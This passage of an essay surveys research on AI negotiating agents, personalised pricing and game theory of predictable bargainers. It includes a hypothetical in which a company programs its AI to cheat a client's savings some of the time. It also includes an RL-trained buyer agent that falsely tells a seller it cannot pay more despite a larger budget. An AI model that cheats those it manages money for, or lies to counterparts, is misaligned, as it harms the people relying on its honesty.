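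In the first experiment, 7,867 newly registered firms each saw one of ten prices, from $19 to $399 a month, chosen at random. The usual price was $99. The firms had already answered questions about themselves and the job they wanted to fill, which gave Dubé and Misra 133 variables. They used these and the firms' decisions to estimate how likely each firm was to subscribe at each price, which is the acceptance probability in the formula above. Assigning prices at random avoids the problem with the dealership's discount records. The researchers then calculated a personalised price for each firm, based on data about that firm. Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue and profit are nearly the same.

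| Pricing | Monthly price | Predicted revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price | $99 | $25.09 |
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 |
| Personalised | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 |
| Personalised, with a cap | $126 to $499 | $42.21 |

Personalised prices would raise ZipRecruiter's profit by 19% over the best single price, $327, and cut its customers' total gain by 25%, or about $24 per firm. Yet 63% of firms would pay less than $327. The losses would fall on a minority, typically larger employers with full-time staff and good benefits, who would pay far more. Personalised pricing looks much worse for customers when compared with the $99 that ZipRecruiter was charging when the study began, because every personalised price was higher than that.

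With the $499 cap, the profit increase shrinks to 8% and the customers' loss to 2%, so most of the harm in the uncapped version comes from very high prices. The effects of those prices are also the least certain part of the study, because about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price anyone had tested.

The second experiment tested the capped version on about 5,300 new firms. Revenue per firm was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalised prices, very close to the model's predictions. Personalised prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, though a gap that large could still be chance (p = 0.069). The experiment therefore supports a moderate gain for the seller, while the 19% and 25% figures depend on the demand model.

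Dubé and Misra also recalculated the prices using every combination of six kinds of customer data. Every combination left customers worse off in total than the best single price did, and the least harmful preserved 87% of their gain under that price. But using more data did not always harm customers more. They gained 1.4% more when the prices used all six kinds than in one version that used only three, much as the buyers' gain in the car example rises before it falls.

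### Price and delivery date

A forecast can create surplus by helping to close more deals. When a deal has several issues, a forecast can also make each deal worth more, as with the warranty earlier. Suppose the car is worth $9,000 to the buyer if it arrives in four weeks, and the dealer would accept $6,000 for that delivery date. Each week sooner adds $200 to the car's value for the buyer and $50 to the dealer's costs.

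If neither side knows the other's priorities, they might split the difference on both issues and agree on $7,500 with delivery in two weeks. The buyer gains $1,900 and the dealer $1,400. If the agent realises that the buyer cares more about speed than the dealer does, it can offer delivery today for $7,750. Delivery two weeks sooner is worth $400 to the buyer and costs the dealer $100, so the surplus grows by $300 and each side gains another $150.

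To find this trade, the agent only has to know that a week matters more to the buyer than to the dealer. The exact figure of $200 is useful for working out that the buyer would pay almost $400 for the faster delivery.

Experiments in which AI agents bargain with each other support this distinction for some models. In *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents swapped two resources, with each agent holding more of the resource the other preferred. In one condition the agents had the counterpart's ranking of the two resources, and in another they had its exact values. Having exact values lowered the total gain for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%. The agents more often answered a good offer with a counteroffer that gave them a larger share of a smaller total. In markets that gave the second agent more room to make such counteroffers, its gain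 rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

Other models did better with the exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, partly because it had missed good trades when it was given only the ranking. With ten resources to trade instead of two, exact values helped nine of the ten models. This suggests that detailed information is useful when good trades are hard to find. Both agents received the information in these tests, so the results don't show how one well-informed agent would affect an uninformed person.

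### What limits the seller's gain

In all the car calculations, only the dealer makes an offer. Erdogan and colleagues also had agents bargain over a single price, and in some runs only the seller knew the other side's exact value. When the seller made the only offer, this knowledge raised its average gain for all ten models, compared with runs in which both sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed. When the buyer made the only offer, the seller could only accept or reject it, so knowing the buyer's limit was of little use, and the seller's gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models.

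When bargaining lasts several rounds, each side can use the other's earlier offers to forecast its next move. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), which also had agents bargain with each other, the most successful sellers opened far above cost and came down gradually, so the price each buyer paid depended on how hard it resisted. Buyers that conceded quickly revealed how much they were willing to pay.

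A rival seller protects the buyer more reliably. Even with a perfect forecast, a seller can't charge the buyer more than the rival's price for an equally good car, and if the rival can make personalised offers too, prices may fall much further. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, describe a classic example from the economists Thisse and Vives. In a version with cars, two dealers stand at opposite ends of a town, and each car costs them $6,000. Buyers are spread evenly along the road between them, and those next door to one dealer would pay $1,000 more to buy there than at the other. Without data, both dealers charge $7,000. With perfect data, they compete for each buyer separately. The farther dealer cuts its price to $6,000, and the nearer one can charge only $6,000 plus the extra that buyer would pay to buy there. Nobody pays more than $7,000, and the average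 price is $6,500.

Rhodes and Zhou show that this result is less general than many later papers assumed. If most buyers have only a weak preference, the single price is already below $7,000, and the few with strong preferences pay more once dealers have data. Buyers as a group are still better off under fairly mild conditions, as long as everybody buys from someone. But when costs are high and many people buy nothing, personalised prices can raise the sellers' profits and leave buyers worse off overall. Some buyers then want only one of the products at a price that covers its cost, so its seller can charge them what a monopolist would. Buyers can also do worse when only one seller has the data than when all sellers have it or none do. Having only one informed seller may well be the usual situation at first, if a large dealer group adopts a forecasting agent before its smaller rivals.

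Repeat business also gives the seller a reason to keep prices down. If each sale brings the dealer $1,000 more from servicing, losing a buyer costs it more, and the best single price in the first example drops from $8,000 to $7,500. At ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra calculated that counting future months would lower the best single price from $327 to $261. Managers there also wanted the $499 cap partly because they feared that higher prices would damage goodwill. In the actual data, however, customers left so quickly that following them for four months barely changed which prices earned the most. A forecast precise enough to let the seller charge each buyer just under their limit would weaken this protection too, unless buyers notice and go elsewhere.

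The remaining limit is that forecasts are often wrong. At ZipRecruiter, personalised prices using all the data earned only 30% of the profit that perfect knowledge of each customer would have brought. Suppose the dealer's agent predicts that a buyer would pay $8,600, but the true figure could be anywhere within $300 of that. If the agent asks for $8,600, half of such buyers refuse and it gains $1,300 on average. If it asks for $8,300, they all accept and it gains $2,300. The agent therefore does better to ask for less than it forecasts, which leaves the buyer $300 on average. *Randomly Wrong Signals* (Lobel, Moreira and Mouchtaki, 2025) recommends a similar discount. Its formula sets the price about $270 below the forecast when the typical error is $100 and buyers' values reach $4,000 above cost.

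Lobel and colleagues also consider a worse kind of error, in which the forecast looks plausible but has nothing to do with the buyer. Suppose 80% of forecasts are like this and the other 20% are exactly right. In the car example, the agent should ignore any forecast below $7,000 and charge the usual $8,000, because trusting a low forecast gains little even if it is right. It should charge the forecast amount if that is between $7,000 and $8,500, and charge $8,500 if the forecast is higher. The dealer's average gain rises only from $1,000 to about $1,081, while the buyers' falls from $500 to about $438.

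A seller that doesn't know how reliable its forecasts are can still do surprisingly well by keeping the forecast secret, as Tang, Tao and Wang (2026) show in *Optimal Pricing with Unreliable Signals*. In one scheme, the seller sets a default price and offers a discount to any buyer who can guess the forecast. Buyers who know that the seller has accurate data about them can guess it, since it equals their own value, and the others can't. The seller then gets the buyer's full value when the forecast is right and at least half of its normal revenue when the forecast is worthless. If it simply charged the predicted value, a worthless forecast could leave it with no revenue. Tang and colleagues call the guessing step mainly a theoretical device, and it only works if buyers know whether the seller's data on them is accurate.

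## When being predictable helps the predicted side

Suppose a buyer will walk away from any price above $7,000, even though the car is worth $9,000 to them, and the dealer's agent predicts this correctly. The agent should ask for $7,000, because a sale at that price earns the dealer $1,000 and a refusal earns nothing. Another buyer, who also values the car at $9,000, complains about every price but accepts anything up to $8,900, so an agent that predicts this correctly asks for $8,900. Both predictions are equally accurate, but the first buyer gains $2,000 and the second gains $100. The agent chooses the price that earns the most given what it predicts the buyer will do, so a predictable buyer does well if that price is low.

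### Binding oneself on purpose

A person can deliberately become stubborn by making a binding decision, which economists call a commitment. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would then cost $21,500 in all, more than it is worth to the buyer, so the buyer would refuse. A seller who understands this does best to accept $16,000, though anger might get in the way.

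Schelling's buyer makes the bet first, and the seller must see it before settling on a price. Proving firmness is usually the hard part, since any buyer can say that $7,000 is their limit. Schelling notes that even a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. If the agent forecasts accurately, it can tell an obstinate buyer from a bluffer, so the obstinate buyer no longer has to prove firmness.

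### The paradox of omniscience

Brams (2007), in *Superior Beings*, a book first published in 1983, used game theory to ask how an all-knowing being would fare against ordinary people. In some games it does worse than they do, which Brams called the paradox of omniscience. His main example is Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Haggling has the same structure if each side must choose between holding out for a good price and giving way:

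| | Dealer gives way | Dealer holds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer gives way** | Price $7,500: buyer gains $1,500, dealer $1,500 | Price $8,000: buyer gains $1,000, dealer $2,000 |
| **Buyer holds out** | Price $7,000: buyer gains $2,000, dealer $1,000 | No deal: both gain $0 |

Each side would like to hold out if the other gives way, and to give way if the other holds out. Suppose the dealer's agent can predict the buyer's choice perfectly, and the buyer knows this. If the buyer gives way, the agent foresees it, holds out and sells at $8,000. If the buyer holds out, the agent foresees that too, gives way and sells at $7,000. The buyer gains $1,000 by giving way and $2,000 by holding out, so the buyer holds out and the dealer gets the worst of the three possible deals.

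Neither side sees the other's choice in this game, but the forecast has the same effect as making the buyer move first. The buyer also has to know about the forecast, because the result requires both omniscience and the other player's awareness of it, according to a note to Brams's chapter, *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. Brams found the paradox in six games with two players and two choices each, including Chicken.

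Brams proposed that the predicting side can escape its disadvantage if the players keep making moves after their first choices. Jordan (2023) replies in *Game theory and omniscience* that there is no escape if each player chooses only once. Most haggling allows further moves. An agent that foresees a buyer refusing $8,000 today can wait to see whether the buyer comes back tomorrow, so the buyer has to stay firm for as long as the agent is willing to wait.

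The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, assume that the predicted player knows how often the forecasts are right, but not what the forecast is this time, and that the predictor always acts on it. Let p be the chance that the forecast is right. In the car example, a buyer who holds out gains $2,000 if the agent predicts this and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who gives way gains $1,000 if the agent predicts it and $1,500 if the agent wrongly expects resistance and gives way as well. Holding out is better on average when

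2,000p > 1,000p + 1,500(1 − p)

which means when p is above 60%. The best base models in the earlier study of human decisions would pass that mark, but most aligned models would not. A buyer who holds out against an agent that relies on an aligned model's forecasts would often just lose the car.

### Spies and leaked plans

Economists have studied similar situations as espionage. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), both players fix their plans before play starts, and one of them can buy noisy information about the other's plan. The other player knows that spying is possible. One application is the chain-store game, in which an established shop wants to deter a newcomer by threatening a price war. If the newcomer opens anyway, sharing the market is more profitable for the shop than fighting, so the threat is normally empty. When the newcomer may spy, the shop has a reason to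 actually plan to fight, because the newcomer may find out whether the threat is real. Solan and Yariv found that spying occurs only if the usual outcome differs from the one that would follow if the spied-on player could commit first.

Not everyone will necessarily hold firm. In an earlier version of the paper, Solan and Yariv (1998) found that when spying is cheap, some established shops fight and others make room for the newcomer. If every shop fought, newcomers would have no reason to pay for information, but shops would gain nothing by planning to fight unless some newcomers paid for it. Car buyers could settle into a similar mix if forecasts were costly. An agent that can forecast each extra buyer for almost nothing has good reason to do so, which makes holding firm more worthwhile.

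Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, reach the same conclusion for players that can simulate an AI agent, meaning run a copy of it to learn what it will do. In one of their games, the simulator gains 2 without simulation and may gain only 1 with it, while the simulated player's gain rises from 1 to 2. The simulator can end up worse off even when simulation is free and optional, because once the other player has fixed a plan, simulating is at least as good as not simulating, and the other player takes advantage of that when making the plan.

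Being predictable can also help both sides when a lack of trust prevents a deal. In another of the paper's examples, Alice can let a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI behaves honestly, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it cheats, she loses everything. Without any way to check, she doesn't invest. If she can pay $7,000 to find out what the AI will do, then in the better equilibrium the company programs it to cheat only 7% of the time. Alice pays for the check five times in six and otherwise trusts the AI without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

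Matsui (1989), in *Information leakage forces cooperation*, considered two players who meet repeatedly. They choose plans for the whole series in advance, knowing there is a small chance that one player's plan will leak and the other can then revise theirs. Matsui showed that even this small chance rules out equilibria in which both players could have done better. The model might fit a fleet manager who buys from the same dealer every month, but it does not fit someone who buys a car every four years.

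### Whether people hold the line

Few car buyers make enforceable bets, but many people refuse an unfair offer without one. In *An Experimental Analysis of Ultimatum Bargaining*, Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) had German students divide small sums in the ultimatum game. Some receivers turned money down, and proposers typically offered about a third of the sum or more. In *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) combined the results of 37 papers and found that, on average, proposers offered 40% of the money and receivers rejected 16% of offers. If the car buyer got 40% of the surplus, the price would be $7,800, compared with the $8,999 predicted by pure self-interest.

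A buyer who refuses out of resentment doesn't need to know about the forecast or plan anything to benefit from being predictable. Knowing about it matters only for a buyer who would otherwise give in, because it gives them a reason to refuse.

These experiments are good evidence that people will refuse a small share, but much weaker evidence that a buyer will insist on $7,000, which leaves the dealer only a third of the surplus. Players in the ultimatum game know how much money there is to divide, whereas a car buyer rarely knows the dealer's cost. A buyer who thinks the dealer paid $8,000 may see $8,400 as a fair price. The 2004 analysis also found that people reject offers less often when the sums are larger. Resentment therefore probably saves most buyers a few hundred dollars, not $2,000. Buyers may also react differently to an offer from a machine.

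### When the dealer commits too

Brams and Kilgour, like Kovařík and colleagues, have the predictor always make its best reply to the forecast, but a dealer may have good reason not to. Suppose 10 of its next 100 buyers will pay no more than $7,000 and the other 90 would pay $8,000. Selling to the 10 firm buyers earns the dealer an extra $10,000 in total. But the dealer loses $1,000 on each of the other buyers who hears about this and learns to hold out. If more than ten do so, the dealer would have been better off turning the firm buyers away.

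Schelling notes that a party with many other negotiations can stake its reputation on standing firm by saying that it would have to give every customer the same favour. Someone buying one car can't say this convincingly. A dealer can also set a minimum price in its agent's software that the agent can't change.

If both sides commit this way, they can lose the deal. Suppose the buyer has made a bet that costs them $2,500 if they pay more than $7,000, and the dealer has locked its agent's minimum at $8,000. At $8,000, the buyer would pay $10,500 in all for a car worth $9,000 to them, so they refuse. No price suits both sides, and the $3,000 surplus is lost. In Schelling's version, two people bargain by letter, and each signs a binding offer before the other's letter arrives.

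If neither side can predict the other, one equilibrium of the game in the table has each side holding out a third of the time. Both then hold out, and fail to agree, in one negotiation out of nine. Each side gains $1,333 on average, instead of the $1,500 it would get if both always gave way. An accurate forecast can prevent these failures, but only if the agent is still free to lower its price when it learns that the buyer is firm.

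### Feigning, randomising and delegating

A buyer who can't commit may try to mislead the forecaster instead. In the earlier example of updating on a refusal, turning down $7,800 lowered the agent's estimate of the chance that the buyer was flexible, so a flexible buyer could gain by refusing and looking poorer than they were. This works best while few buyers do it. If every flexible buyer refused, while tight buyers still refused 80% of the time, a refusal would raise the chance that the buyer was flexible to about 65% once the agent had updated its records.

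False claims have a similar weakness, because a record of what a person said and then did can expose them, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Honest buyers also suffer if the agent learns to distrust everyone.

Staying silent can be just as revealing. *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* studies a firm whose rival spies on its prices. A low-cost firm may want to delay setting its price until spying is useless, but the delay changes what the rival believes about the firm's costs, which defeats the purpose. If the spy is a double agent or passes on distorted reports, the rival can only partly work out the truth.

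Hiding preferences does further harm when a deal covers more than the price. In the delivery example, a buyer who pretends not to care about the date misses the trade that would have earned each side another $150.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe how suspicion changes over repeated dealings between a spy and a target. A spy who acts boldly on secret information reveals that they have it. If the spy holds back, the target becomes less suspicious and more truthful, which makes acting boldly more tempting. If a dealer's agent always charged repeat customers just under the most they will pay, they would presumably learn to stop revealing that limit.

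Randomising helps only if the predictor can't foresee the result. In a guessing game from Kovařík and colleagues, one player picks a number from 1 to N and the other wins by naming it. A predictor that knows only that the pick is random wins one time in N, while one that knows the pick always wins. In another example from the same paper, two partners would each earn 100 from a joint business. One of them chooses the password that protects the profits. If the other can predict the password, they can steal the money. The partner choosing it expects this and refuses the partnership, so both miss out on the 100.

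In haggling, the agent's best asking price depends on how often the buyer would refuse a higher one. Suppose the buyer tosses a coin to set a limit of either $7,000 or $8,900, and the agent knows the odds but not the result. Asking for $7,000 earns the dealer $1,000 for certain. Asking for $8,900 earns $2,900 half the time, or $1,450 on average, so the agent asks for $8,900 and half the deals fail. The buyer's average gain is only $50. If the buyer instead holds to $7,000 two times out of three, the higher price earns the dealer just $967 on average, so the agent asks for $7,000 and the buyer gains $2,000. Being erratic therefore isn't enough to protect the buyer, who needs to refuse the higher price often enough to make it less profitable for the dealer, though not every time.

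Predicting only the odds of a move can be bad for trust, however. Kovařík and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, proved that this kind of simulation no longer helps both players in every trust game. In the example of Alice's savings, she breaks even if the AI is honest 80% of the time, so the company can let it cheat in almost 20% of cases and still keep her business. The check then leaves her with almost no gain, so she has no reason to pay $7,000 for it. Kovařík and Conitzer also found exceptions, for example when the simulator can choose how much to entrust.

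The remaining defence is to send someone else. Schelling gives the example of an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A car buyer could send a friend with $7,000 in cash and no authority to spend more, or give fixed instructions to their own AI agent. Predicting that the buyer would eventually give in then doesn't help the dealer, provided the dealer knows about the instructions and cannot reach the buyer.

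Such arrangements can fail. Schelling points out that the seller of the house could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Fixed instructions also can't be adjusted if the buyer has misjudged the dealer. If the dealer's lowest acceptable price turns out to be $7,200, the friend comes home without a car that was worth $9,000 to the buyer.

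## How well negotiating agents use what they know

In the calculations so far, the dealer's agent receives a forecast and picks the best price given that forecast. A pricing formula does this automatically, but a language model that haggles in ordinary sentences has to work out what to ask for, what to give up in return and when to stop, so it could have a lot of information about a buyer and still get a poor deal.

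### An informed seller that gained nothing

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with pairs of AI agents negotiating the sale of a car. Each contract had ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, car model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. For every trial, the researchers randomly weighted how much each side cared about each term. An agent's score for a contract was the weighted sum, rescaled so that its ideal contract scored 1 and the worst one it could sign scored 0.

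In some conditions, one or both agents also saw a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into critical, important and flexible. Agents that saw the list were prompted to exploit it by demanding something for every concession and leaving the other side just enough to accept. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Who saw the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Combined | No deal |
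|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list of what the buyer wanted, the seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The standard errors are just under 0.02, so the seller's loss could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain almost certainly isn't. At the very least, the seller got no benefit from the list.

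The information did have some value. When both sides had it, their combined score rose by 0.052, the kind of gain we would expect from the warranty and delivery examples, but the buyer received all of it.

To check whether this happened because the agents ignored or misread the list, the researchers had a language model compare the preferences mentioned in each agent's private reasoning with the counterpart's true top five. Informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time by the middle of the talks. Informed sellers took longer to reach that level but were still much more accurate than uninformed ones. Before any offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service but cared little about the trade-in or the down payment, so the buyer could push on those.

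Agents had trouble turning this knowledge into good offers. Each time an agent changed its offer, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far the offer moved towards what the agent thought its counterpart wanted, and whether it also moved towards the agent's own top priorities. For example, a dealer that adds a luxury interior moves in both directions if it also raises the price by $1,000, but only gives something away if it leaves the price alone. When agents made concessions, their progress on their own priorities was usually close to zero or negative. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions, and it seems to have used the list partly as a guide to what to give away.

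Sellers were especially generous. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. When the seller gave way on the model or interior, the price was within $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way. These features made up more than half of the buyer's score, while price made up only 17%.

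In 123 trials involving a sedan, the final price was closely related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price. The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so this correlation doesn't show that the opening price influenced the final one. If it does, an agent could benefit by proposing a favourable price first, even without a model of its counterpart.

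Cosentino and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with a template. Before every offer, each agent had to write out a package of one thing to concede and one thing to demand. Among informed agents, this brought the deals no closer to the efficient ones, where neither side can gain unless the other loses. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%. In one exchange, each package made sense alone, but the second undid the first. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000.

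The main experiments used Qwen3-235B. When the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 instead, informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. Both models date from 2025, and newer models are more capable. The prompts may also have made the agents more willing to concede than a real dealer's agent would be. The researchers told every agent that making a deal was important and, from the sixteenth turn, told it to converge. They also set each side's reservation value at the worst contract it could sign, so almost any deal was better than none.

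### Facts and probabilities

An agent that gets a bad deal may have misjudged its counterpart, or it may have judged correctly and played badly. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench to separate these two causes. The counterpart is a program whose rules the researchers wrote. Its hidden type consists of its reservation value, urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A language model puts the program's moves into words but can't change them. Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations over a single price.

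Since the researchers know the program's rules, they can calculate the correct probability of each type after every message. They can also calculate a reference policy that plays well against the program. They then compare four average gains:

1. The agent works out the counterpart's type on its own.
2. The agent receives the correct probabilities in every round.
3. The agent learns the counterpart's actual type.
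4. The reference policy plays instead of the agent.

Suppose a dealer's agent gains $1,000 per car on its own, $1,100 with the correct probabilities and $1,500 when it knows the buyer's type, while the reference policy gains $2,000. Of the $1,000 gap between the agent and the reference policy, poor inference accounts for 10%, remaining uncertainty about the buyer for 40%, and poor use of known facts for 50%.

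These are the results for four of the models. The three parts add up to 100%, and a part can be negative if the extra information made an agent do worse or if the agent beat the reference policy.

| Model | Poor inference | Remaining uncertainty | Poor use of known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

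GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, showed an extreme form of the problem that Cosentino and colleagues found. It closed almost none of the gap even when it had the counterpart's exact limit. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, beat the reference policy, which relies on a simplified calculation, once it had the counterpart's type. So a strong model can use information about its counterpart, at least when price is the only issue and the information is certain.

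However, Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the correct probabilities. This is a problem because next-move forecasts are usually probabilities. A developer could work around this by having ordinary code turn the probabilities into a price and leaving only the wording to the language model. Cui and Lin's full system for dividing camping supplies worked much like this. Some of the remaining uncertainty is also unavoidable, since no real agent sees a buyer's exact type.

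More accurate beliefs didn't reliably lead to better deals. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its counterpart but took 60% of the available surplus, counting failed talks as zero. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate and took 69%. GPT-4o mini took 19%, about half as much as a simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer. The other twelve models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, so completion rates alone don't show most of these differences.

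Zhang and colleagues also varied how much the wording of the counterpart program's messages revealed about its true stance. All thirteen models took 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less of the surplus when the wording was informative. The researchers suggest that friendly messages led agents to concede too much, while pressure disrupted their bargaining. The loss was smaller in a version based on real Amazon products, where a public reference price gave the agents more reliable information. Even so, extra information about the counterpart made these agents worse at bargaining, much as the forecasters in the prisoner's dilemma experiment did worse when they believed people's promises.

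The newest models in TERMS-Bench are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and stronger ones have come out since. The experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, which included the later GPT-6 Sol, fit the same pattern. Knowing exact values helped sellers that made a single final offer, but could do harm when counteroffers were possible. Today's agents can probably exploit a known limit in a simple sale. The doubt is mainly about whether they can do so in longer talks with several issues.

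### Training an agent to hold out

Developers can also train a model specifically to bargain. In reinforcement learning, the model takes part in many negotiations and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method doesn't require examples of good negotiations or labels for the model's messages.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer this way. They used a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, with an untrained copy of the same model as the seller, and 802 products from Amazon. The buyer knew its own budget B but not the seller's cost C. If they agreed on a price P, the buyer's reward was

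(B − P) / |B − C|

For the car, with a budget of $9,000 and a cost of $6,000, the buyer got a reward of 0.5 at a price of $7,500 and 0.9 at $6,300. If the talks failed, the reward was 0. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so any deal would have brought a negative reward and the buyer's best choice was to walk away. Offering more than the budget ended the talks with a reward of −1.

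On 128 products not used in training, the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals rose from 24% before training to 84% after. The share of talks that ended in a deal also rose, from 73% to 92%. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort, a far stronger model in general, closed deals as often as the trained buyer but took only 44% of the surplus.

The buyer improved unevenly. At first it learned to open with much lower offers, and its share went up. Then its offers got so low that many sellers refused, and the number of deals fell. It raised its opening offers a little, and the number of deals rose again. Later in training it lowered its opening offers again, but it kept the seller talking for longer and still closed about 90% of deals.

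One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained model opened at $50, received a counteroffer of $60, and then offered its full $56 budget. The trained model opened at $10, raised its offer to $25 and then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher, although its budget allowed another $26. It bought the cologne for $30, which gave it about 79% of the surplus.

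The buyer can do all this without a good model of the seller. Its reward doesn't depend on any forecast, and opening low and holding firm at the end would work on any seller that tends to concede. Liu and colleagues attribute the later gains to persuasion, but they didn't test the buyer's words separately from its offers. They could have done so by combining the trained model's offers with the untrained model's messages.

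The results against tougher sellers suggest that much of the 84% came from the seller's softness. When the researchers told the seller to be stubborn, the trained buyer's share fell to 13%, though no other buyer got above 2%. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, it earned an average reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. The 0.41 is uncertain because the paper reports it both as the average reward, which counts failed talks as 0, and as the share of surplus in completed deals. These can't both be right if a quarter of the talks failed, as the paper also reports.

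### Finding the buyer who can pay

In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most of the same team then trained a seller in a market where it helps to know who can afford more. The seller has one item and talks privately with each of three possible buyers. One buyer can pay 40% to 55% of the list price, another 65% to 80%, and the third 100% to 115%. The seller doesn't know which is which, and all three have to open with an offer of 25% to 30% of the list price, so their first bids reveal very little. The seller can send seven messages in total. The buyers are copies of the trained buyer from the first study.

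The seller's reward was the sale price minus its cost, divided by the list price minus its cost, and capped at 1. Failed talks earned 0, and offering to sell below cost earned −1. Training raised the seller's average share in completed deals from 5% to 70%, and its deal rate from 36% to 83%. The proportion of its deals that were with the richest buyer rose from 57% to 99.5%. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning effort contacted nearly all the buyers but sold to the richest one only 38% of the time.

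The trained seller has, to some extent, learned to read people. In one example, it was selling a stroller caddy that cost it $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99. It asked all three buyers for the full list price. Two didn't raise their bids enough, while the third went from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. By asking for a high price, the seller was both bargaining and finding out which buyers had money.

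But the 99.5% overstates how much the seller relied on reading the buyers. A 70% share on the caddy means a price of about $30, and the middle buyer could never pay more than $28. A seller that insists on prices this high will end up selling to the richest buyer because nobody else can afford them.

A second test helps separate finding the right buyer from holding out for a better price. Five buyers had budgets from 40% to 115% of the list price and could open with any bid. Of the trained seller's completed deals, 71% were with the richest buyer. The figure for GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off was 69%, even though it usually talked to only one buyer. The richest buyer made the highest opening bid 64% of the time, so following that bid worked quite well. The trained seller took 77% of the surplus in its completed deals and GPT-5.1 took 26%, so the trained seller's advantage here came almost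 entirely from holding out for a better price. It also lost more sales, reaching a deal in 71% of negotiations against GPT-5.1's 92%, but its average reward was still more than twice as high.

### Firmness before and after training

Untrained models show the same pattern. In the tournament in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, five models played 15,000 negotiations without knowing each other's reservation values. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other four opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any of them. When a profitable deal was possible, o3 reached one 96% of the time and took 77% of the surplus in those deals.

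o3 took 88% of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, which conceded quickly, and 68% against another copy of itself. It therefore charged softer counterparts more without forecasting anything beforehand. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most accommodating buyer, took the smallest share of the surplus and closed the fewest deals.

The paper also reports an attempt to train smaller models, with much less impressive results than those of Liu and colleagues. The researchers first trained versions of Qwen3 to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. Against GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter version increased its share of the surplus from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. The 14-billion-parameter version became so selective as a seller that its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning then restored its deal rate to 99%, but its share of the surplus returned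 to 40%, almost exactly its level before any training.

The researchers blame the reward. The model could earn up to 1 point for its share of the surplus and up to 1.5 points for valid, consistent offers. It earned no surplus points for either walking away or selling at a loss, so it had good reason to close any deal it could. This probably explains why the smaller model started selling below cost again. It can't fully explain the lost surplus, because failed talks also earned 0 in both studies by Liu and colleagues, and those agents learned to hold out. The studies also differed in starting models, training partners and how much of the reward depended on price. Reinforcement learning can produce a hard bargainer, but small changes to the set-up seem to matter a great deal.

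In all these experiments the counterpart was a program, but a person who hears an opening bid of $10 for a $70 bottle of cologne may take offense and stop replying.

### A stronger agent on one side

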